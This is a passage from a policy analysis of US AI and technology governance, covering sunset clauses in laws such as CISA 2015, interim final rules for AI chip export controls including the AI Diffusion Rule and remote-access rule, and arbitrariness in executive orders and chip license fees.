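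The next deadline, in June 2015, had a different result. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the program to the press. An independent federal board on privacy and civil liberties then studied it and found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 expired on June 1, and the next day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The R Street Institute credits the sunset clause, which Senator Ron Wyden had insisted on, with creating an opportunity for the debate.

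The same expiry clause led to an uninformed renewal in 2011 and a serious reform in 2015. Between those votes, lawmakers learned what the program did, and an outside body judged whether it worked. The deadline then stopped the program's supporters from winning by delay. Without it, they could probably have blocked a reform bill for much longer.

### A cybersecurity law that almost everyone supported

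The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. In July 2025 the GAO confirmed that the seven lead agencies had fully implemented the law, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late*. Both parties supported renewal.

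The law expired anyway on September 30, 2025. In November Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. Congress renewed it in February until September 30, and in September until December 11. The February renewal covered the past lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This protected companies that had kept sharing information, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

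Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of the law, was largely responsible for the stalemate. He refused to support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to remove posts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The amendment had little to do with how well the law worked, but the expiry date gave Paul leverage he would not have had under a permanent law.

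Lobbying did return. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years through the annual defense bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The law appears to help the public as well as these groups, so their lobbying was not obviously wasteful.

The effect on companies seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. But Denis Calderone, a technology executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), said that some organizations had stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Both accounts are impressions, not measurements, though they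 fit the idea that doubt mainly deters companies that have not yet invested.

Lawmakers have also learned little from the repeated deadlines. Daniel wants new definitions for AI, including one for "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Extensions of a few months leave time only to change the expiry date, so he asked for a medium-length renewal that would give lawmakers time to write the definitions.

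### Who needs the vote on AI preemption

The ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would also have expired, after ten years. Two days before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the term to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety. The deal collapsed within about a day, and Blackburn sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. The shorter term did not win over the ban's opponents, perhaps because five years is still a long time in AI.

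The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft bill, limited its preemption of state laws to three years. It would have spared state laws on the use of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal standards, enforceable by state attorneys general, would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the preemption a "generational mistake". Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, does not include the three-year clause.

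Who has to win the next vote depends on which parts of a law expire. The table assumes a federal law that both imposes a safety duty and preempts state laws.

| What expires | If Congress then does nothing | Who needs a new law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the preemption | States can regulate again, and companies must also obey the federal duty. | Companies |
| Only the safety duty | Companies have no federal duty, and states cannot fill the gap. | Supporters of safety rules |
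| Both | States can regulate again, and there is no federal duty. | Anyone who prefers one national rule |
| Neither | The federal duty stays, and states stay out. | Anyone who wants a change |

The first arrangement gives supporters of safety rules the most leverage. Preemption usually doesn't repeal a state law, so California could start enforcing SB 53 again the day the preemption ended. Companies that wanted to avoid this would have to offer something in return, such as stricter federal testing. The second arrangement is the most dangerous for the public, because a deadlocked Congress would leave frontier AI with neither federal nor state safety rules.

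Companies are well placed to win a renewal, though. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that campaigns for national AI rules in place of separate state ones. Such committees can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Congress has also made a similar temporary preemption permanent. In 1998 it banned states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. It renewed the ban repeatedly, sometimes after short lapses, and made it permanent in 2016. The original law created a commission to study internet taxes, but its members included executives of companies such as AT&T and America Online. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority that the law required for a formal recommendation. The ban may have been a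 good policy, but its first expiry date did not produce an agreed review.

### What makes a renewal a real review

The commission on internet taxes failed partly because companies with a stake in the result sat on it. The privacy board that studied phone records had no such stake, and it could read classified documents. An evaluator of AI rules would need access to companies' confidential test results. Frazier proposes that university centers on AI law evaluate state AI laws. They could compare legal texts and interview companies, but without legal powers they would see only what companies chose to show them. An office that reports to Congress would be better placed, and the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential control of agencies seems to allow one.

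The evaluator also has to ask whether the rule worked. The GAO found that agencies had done what CISA 2015 required, but this does not show how many attacks the information sharing prevented. For a frontier AI rule, useful questions would include whether the required tests found dangers that companies had missed, and whether companies then changed anything.

Nobody can tell at the deadline what a rule has changed without records from before it began. Lawmakers could require companies to report past incidents and existing safety practices in the rule's first months, then collect the same information every year. Test results would be better evidence than spending, because companies can spend less when they doubt the rule will be renewed.

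Even a good evaluation achieves little if one senator can prevent a vote. Gersen describes a 1979 proposal by Senator Edward Kennedy for regular reviews of federal agencies. If the committees in charge did not act on the president's recommendations within a year, they would have gone to a floor vote in each house. Congress never adopted the proposal. A similar rule for CISA 2015 would have let the Senate vote on renewal despite Paul's objections.

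The right length for a term depends on how quickly evidence arrives and on how much companies must invest. Suppose again that a company can build a laboratory that costs 100 and saves it 30 at the end of each year the testing law lasts, with interest at 10 percent. Three years of savings are worth about 75 today. If lawmakers will decide after three years whether to make the law permanent, the company builds at once only if it puts the chance of renewal above about one in three, and otherwise does better to wait for the vote. Five years of savings are worth about 114, more than the laboratory costs, so with a five-year term the company builds at once whatever it expects lawmakers to do.

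A short term can also leave little evidence to evaluate. If a three-year law delays its main duties for 18 months, as the SAFE AI Act would, and the evaluator and Congress need nine months at the end, only nine months of evidence remain. The term should therefore start when the duties take effect. For a testing duty, five years with a public evaluation every year seems better than three years with one evaluation at the end, because yearly reports let lawmakers amend the law early if AI changes faster than expected. Preemption can have a shorter term, since companies benefit from it immediately and do not have to build anything first.

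## What happens when a rule takes effect first and comments come later?

Congress often takes years to pass or repeal a law, and even a renewal that both parties want can stall. A federal agency can sometimes change the law overnight by putting a regulation into force first and inviting comments afterwards. The US government has made its main rules on exporting AI chips this way.

### The usual procedure and its exceptions

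US agencies normally make regulations by notice and comment, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone can send comments, usually for a month or two. The agency must then consider the comments, explain its decision and publish the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. A court can throw out a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency ignored a serious objection.

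Comments give officials information they lack, since the companies that must comply often know more about how a technology works. The delay also gives companies time to prepare for a rule. Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, so companies can expect a finished rule to last for some time even after a new president decides to cancel it.

The act lets an agency skip the proposal for "good cause", when the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency has to give its reasons, and courts sometimes reject them. The Federal Aviation Administration skipped the proposal when it required stronger cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks. Agencies also use the exception for small corrections that nobody would comment on.

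Rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" are exempt too. Some courts allow this exemption only when a public debate would clearly damage relations with other countries, because otherwise almost any rule on trade or immigration would qualify.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from notice and comment, whether or not there is an emergency. It also blocks the usual lawsuits claiming that a rule is arbitrary, though a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce can therefore issue or cancel an export rule in a day, which makes these rules almost as easy to reverse as an executive order.

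### How an interim final rule works

An interim final rule is final because it binds people from the start, and interim because the agency says it may revise it. The process usually has five steps:

1. The agency writes the rule, and other departments review it in private.
2. The agency publishes the rule in the Federal Register, explains why it skipped the proposal and sets an effective date, which can be the same day.
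3. Companies must comply from that date, unless the agency sets a later one for compliance.
4. The public sends comments, usually for one to four months.
5. The agency confirms the rule, amends it or withdraws it. If the agency does nothing, the rule stays in force.

Agencies that ask for comments after issuing a rule often fail to respond to them. GAO's 2012 study *Federal Rulemaking* found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and 44 percent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. Of the 123 such major rules in GAO's sample, agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77, but for 26 of these they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

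In *Interim-Final Rules* (1999), the law professor Michael Asimow treated rules that take effect before public comment as a compromise between speed and public participation. The compromise depends on the agency considering the comments and issuing a final rule, but an agency has less reason to act on comments once its rule is in force. Changing the rule means admitting a mistake and disturbing companies that have already complied.

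Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule prevents harm worth 5 a month and that proposing it first would take a year. The delay would allow harm worth 60, plus perhaps 20 more because buyers would stock up before the rule took effect. Suppose also that the interim rule contains mistakes that comments on a proposal would have caught, and that these cost companies 4 a month. If the agency corrects the mistakes after six months, they cost 24, and the interim rule is better. If the agency never reads the comments, the mistakes cost more than 80 after 20 months, and proposing the rule first would have been better.

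In 1988 Congress set a three-year limit on temporary tax regulations, so the Treasury has to finalize them within that time or they expire, but export rules have no such deadline.

### Controls on chips and model weights

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, so a government that controls who can buy the chips also influences who can train such models, and where. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model, so controlling the weights influences who can use it. Export controls on chips and weights are therefore a form of frontier AI oversight. They mostly limit who may have the technology, whereas California's SB 53 covers how developers manage its risks.

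The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China with an interim final rule in October 2022. The first reason for the controls listed in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* is to limit China's access to the future of AI. A year later BIS revised the controls with another interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

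The first version of the chip export controls contained technical mistakes. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data with one another, and manufacturers could sell chips with a lower stated speed. Officials also underestimated how well many weaker chips together could train a model. Chip engineers could probably have pointed out both problems if the rule had been proposed for comment first, but that would also have given Chinese companies months to stock up. In a commentary on the 2023 revision, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) argued that export controls have to remain "a moving target" because the technology changes so quickly.

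The controls have lasted more than four years and remained in force through a change of president, though the Trump administration has loosened them. Exporters still need licenses, but in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny them for some advanced chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

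China's main regulation on generative AI is also labeled interim. Seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and regulators were still registering AI services under them in 2025. The label is a poor guide to how long a Chinese rule will last. China collected its value-added tax under "interim regulations" from 1994 until a permanent law took effect in January 2026. Regulators also took comments on the generative AI measures before they took effect in August 2023, publishing a draft in April, accepting comments for a month and then softening several demands.

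### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have been able to buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained almost shut out. Every other country, including Poland and India, would have faced a cap of about 50,000 leading chips through 2027, which it could have exceeded through special agreements or approved data centers.

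The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a customer receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power, each year without a license. That equals roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022 with a TPP of about 15,800.

The rule also contained the first US export controls on AI models, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes. A developer would have needed a license to export the weights of a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, unless it had published them. Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could still have exported such weights to most places if they stored them in facilities that met security standards. A cloud provider that helped a company based elsewhere train such a model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned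 to export the model.

The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. Some of the security standards did not apply until January 2026. The delay gave companies much of the warning that notice and comment would have provided. It also let the next president decide what to do with the rule before most of its requirements applied.

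Nvidia, which sells chips, called the rule misguided, and an Oracle executive described it as one of the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry. Two members of the European Commission complained because the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 countries in the middle group. But Anthropic, which develops frontier models and does not sell chips, supported the rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it.

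Companies had to prepare before the argument over the rule was settled. At the end of January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised them to start building the procedures they would need to win licenses. The law firm expected the reasons behind the rule to keep motivating officials under President Trump. The governments of Poland and Switzerland, both in the middle group, also pressed Washington for better access.

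On May 13, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, a research firm, reported that BIS also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The same week, Trump announced a deal for a huge AI data center complex in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-group country. Gibson Dunn was partly right. The administration kept trying to limit China's access, but it gave up the worldwide system that companies had been preparing for.

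### Eighteen months without an answer

BIS wrote on its web page that it had "announced" the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, but in the PDF version of the announcement it wrote that it had "initiated" the rescission. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and legally in effect, for another 18 months.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule. The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gave Congress a fast way to cancel regulations, requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. Commerce replied that it had only described how it would use its enforcement staff.

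GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May. It accepted that an agency can choose which violations to pursue first. But Commerce's press release had told every exporter that nobody would have to follow a rule that was still part of the regulations, and GAO concluded that this changed exporters' rights and duties. The press release was therefore itself a rule, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress. GAO had no power to make Commerce do so.

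Exporters also did not know whether an older control still applied. Since November 2023 they had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even if the buyer was in a third country. The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement into the same section of the regulations as its own worldwide system, which BIS then stopped enforcing. On May 31, 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The firm advised companies that might have violated it to consider reporting themselves.

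A promise not to enforce a rule protects companies much less than repeal does. BIS could have resumed enforcement, and the government generally has five years to punish an export violation, so a later administration might have penalized violations from this period. A cautious company would have kept following the rule while its competitors ignored it.

Export rules are exempt from notice and comment, so that requirement does not explain the delay. Commerce could have published a rescission in May 2025 without asking for comments first, as it eventually did in November 2026. It may have waited because deleting the whole rule would also have deleted the older controls the rule had absorbed, so officials had to write replacements. But they could have restored the older text in the same document and left the new policy for later.

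### The remote-access rule

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers.

BIS had allowed such rentals for years. It concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS clear power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but BIS issued the November rule without waiting for it to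 become law.

The rule regulates the supply of chips instead of the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, and "significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, or about 760 H100 chips. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

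Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Three dates follow from the rule:

| Date | What happens |
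| --- | --- |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect. |
| January 19, 2027 | The public's 60 days for comments end. |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must have a license or face future export restrictions. |

The rule finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept some parts, such as an exception for companies that need chips for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

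### What speed gained and what it cost

The rule took effect immediately, which prevented a rush of exports to the five added countries. Much of the industry had expected a rule on remote access, but Morrison Foerster says some of the other changes came as a surprise. If BIS had published a proposal first, buyers in Malaysia or Singapore could have ordered a year's supply of chips while officials read comments.

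The argument for speed is much weaker for remote access itself, because the government had long known about the gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that rented access to Nvidia chips it could not buy. When the rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS could have published a proposal when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and finished the ordinary procedure by November 2026.

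The AI Diffusion Rule would also have narrowed the gap. Data center owners who bought chips under its main exception for partner countries had to promise to get permission before renting them to companies from outside those countries for training the most powerful models. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it gave up that limit and had no replacement for 18 months. Reversing the rule so quickly probably harmed security more than taking a few months of comments on a new rule would have.

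Companies are already bearing costs because BIS did not propose the rule first. Morrison Foerster names the 12 million threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers as the main points companies should consider commenting on. But existing services need their licenses only 29 days after the comments close. Even if BIS later raises the threshold, a cloud company may already have paid lawyers to apply for a license it does not need, or ended contracts with customers it could have kept.

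The rule may also make companies trust BIS's informal advice less. Data center operators who rented chips to Chinese customers had relied on its published opinions. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of some of those past arrangements. BIS can narrow its opinion, but companies will probably be more careful about relying on the next one.

It is also unclear how much BIS's specialists shaped the text. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Outside comments are especially useful when the usual experts have had less say, but in this case they will arrive after the rule has taken effect.

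BIS could have split the rule. The license requirement for the five countries needed surprise to work, but surprise mattered less for the threshold and the definition of linked data centers. Even a 30-day proposal for those two parts would have let engineers test them.

### The procedure or the president?

The AI Diffusion Rule would be a misleading example if it failed only because the next president disliked it, so the table compares it with four other export rules that BIS issued as interim final rules.

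| Rule | President who issued it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls on China, October 2022 | Biden | Biden tightened them, and Trump kept them but eased some licenses. |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Biden | Trump stopped enforcement after four months and removed most of it after 22. |
| Checks on chip factories, January 2025 | Biden | Trump kept them and later tightened them. |
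| Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | Trump | Trump suspended it for a year after six weeks. |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Trump | It is in force, and comments are open. |

The rule on chip factories is the best comparison, because BIS issued it in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule and by the same procedure. It required factories to check whether the chips they made were really AI chips for restricted customers. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS said it was responding to requests from the public. The Trump administration kept the rule, and in April 2026 BIS gave chip designers until December 31 to apply for approved status. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore failed because the new administration disliked its content, particularly the limits on friendly countries and on American sales there,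 and not because of the procedure.

The September 2025 rule was reversed without a change of president. It extended the restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to subsidiaries that were at least half owned by them. BIS suspended it from November 10, after Trump agreed to a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). Under notice and comment, the rule would still have been a proposal when the truce came, and exporters would not have had to start checking who owned their customers.

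Five rules are too few to measure how much the procedure matters, and all of them concern exports, where politics can change quickly. But they suggest that presidents decide which rules survive, and that how much companies have to do before they learn a rule's fate depends on the procedure. If the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule as a proposal, the Trump administration could have withdrawn it in a day, and exporters would not have spent 18 months under a law that nobody enforced.

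An interim final rule on testing AI models for dangerous abilities would probably fall outside the export exemption, so the agency would need to convince a court that it had good cause to skip comments. A sudden discovery, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, might be enough. A general fear of AI probably would not suffice, because officials have had years of warnings and could have published a proposal.

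## When does freedom to change the rules become arbitrary?

A president can change an executive order within a day, and the Commerce Department can change an export rule just as fast. They can use that speed to respond to new evidence, or to reward a supporter or punish a critic, and the text of the new rule may look the same either way.

In practice, a policy change is arbitrary if officials treat similar cases differently, give no reasons, or let the result depend on who reached them. A policy can change often without being arbitrary. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit for AI development changes in every period, but only in response to evidence. A company's access to officials also does little on its own to show that a change was arbitrary, since a company that can telephone the president may also have the better argument.

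### Three years of executive orders

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order as one of 78 Biden actions, without giving a reason specific to AI. Three days later, he told agencies to undo anything they had done under the order that held back American AI.

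The repeal was abrupt but not very arbitrary. Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform, so companies had warning, and the duty ended for every developer at once.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so this one told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The law firm Lathrop GPM treats the December order as the forerunner of the June 2026 order.

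In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, and some officials began to talk about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The White House invited technology executives to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch Trump sign what became the June order, then canceled the event hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly the president's AI czar, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump's public explanation was that the order might endanger the country's lead over China, Newsday reported.

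Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony. Its text was nearly identical to a leaked draft from May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main change cut the government's early look at new models from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, thought Sacks had "won the battle" over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

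Legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their critique "AI Governance by Phone Call". Access to Trump seems to have determined when he signed, and it probably shortened the testing window to 30 days. That might be plenty of time to test a model's hacking skills, but nobody had to explain the choice. An agency writing a regulation would have had to explain it, and people who wanted 90 days could have responded.

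### What became of the voluntary scheme

The June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking skills. Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing and created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

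Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were already on the market. *The Captured Exception*, a Substack essay by Harmonious Discourse, explains that the limit applied to foreign users, but Anthropic had no realistic way to check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

According to the law firm Paul Weiss, news reports said that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of their safeguards. The evidence included a report by Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models. Tech Policy Press noted in an interview with the security expert Alex Stamos that independent researchers who studied it had concluded that it did not show the worst case, a model writing working attack code. Commerce may still have been right to act, but it restricted one company's models on evidence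 that outsiders could not fully check, while other American companies were close behind, according to War on the Rocks. Anthropic later resumed public sales and released a new version of Fable in November.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary access by its August 1 deadline, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had shown the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the administration to release it (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models it covered and whether developers could still share those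 models with foreign governments.

Companies had reasons to take part anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) had already advised developers in June to consider adding up to 30 days to their release schedules. After the shutdown, a developer that refused access also had to wonder whether it would be the next to receive an export letter. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Hashim and colleagues took much the same view in December.

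Six companies made further promises in the White House pact of September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four controls: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Developers outside the group may have to accept standards that their largest competitors wrote.

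The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about what later administrations could do with such a system. Today a developer may have to show that its model won't help users build a cyberweapon, but a future official could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Without a published text, it would be hard to show that the condition had changed.

### The price of a chip license

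Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell to China under the 2023 export rules. In April 2025 the administration required a license for it anyway, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter. The policy then changed several times.

| Date | US policy on chips for China | Government's share |
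| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license, and sales stop. | None |
| August 2025 | Nvidia can sell the H20 again, and its rival AMD can sell the similar MI308. | 15 percent of revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to vetted customers. | 25 percent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department reviews H200 applications one by one. | 25 percent, as a tariff |
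| November 2026 | Commerce tightens the rules on Chinese use of chips in other countries. | 25 percent on H200s |

The licenses produced few sales at first. House records show that officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to hurry. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In August Nvidia wrote down $400 million of unsold H200s, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

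Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, but it didn't explain why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington's changes caused the loss in 2025, but Beijing's limits explain much of the trouble in 2026.

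### Was the government extracting a rent?

Jensen Huang, who negotiated the H200 deal for Nvidia, told House committees on December 1, 2026, that Trump first demanded 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales and that he suggested 15 percent in response. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

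This resembles rent extraction, in which officials withhold a benefit until somebody pays. But the money goes to the Treasury rather than to anyone's campaign, and taxing a very profitable company may be good for the public.

The administration defended the sales as good for the country. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling such chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, he promised to protect national security, create jobs and keep the American lead in AI. He also thought the country deserved something in return for allowing the sales.

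Most of these are reasons to sell the chips, not to charge a fee. A 25 percent payment does not make a chip less dangerous if it would help the Chinese military, and if it would not, the ban had little purpose. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". A fee could make sense as a price on a modest harm, like a tax on pollution, but it should then be based on an estimate of that harm. The rates of 50, 15 and 25 percent look more like negotiating positions.

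A company that has already made its chips is also as exposed to rule changes as a telephone company that has already laid its cables. Suppose a chip costs 50 to make and can be sold for 100 in China but nowhere else. Before making it, the company would refuse to give up more than half of the price. Once the chip is made, the company would accept almost any share of the price rather than get nothing.

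The law also limits the government's ability to sell export permission. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. The 15 percent deal was not based on any published regulation. The government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff instead, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States before going to China. This workaround is less arbitrary because the tariff is public and applies to any company with a similar chip. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would comply with a fee that followed proper procedures and covered the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance.

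Cameron reports that White House officials have also considered a government stake in Nvidia. If the government bought one, its license decisions would affect the value of its investment.

### What courts require when an agency changes its mind

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has applied this test to several policy changes.

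In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration canceled the order in 1981, arguing that most carmakers would choose belts that owners could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the cancellation because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. Agencies therefore need evidence and reasons to repeal a rule, just as they do to adopt one. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, added that a new administration may weigh the costs and benefits differently.

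*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made it easier for agencies to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided to treat them as violations. The Court upheld the change 5–4. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better. It must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

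In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end a program that protected about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children. One reason was that the department had not considered how people had relied on the program when they started degrees and jobs or bought homes. The Court agreed that the department could end the program if it did so properly. It also refused to consider reasons that officials supplied only after people had sued.

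But relying on vague advice is risky. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had changed what evidence it wanted. The Court unanimously disagreed because the agency's guidance had never committed it to accepting a particular kind of study.

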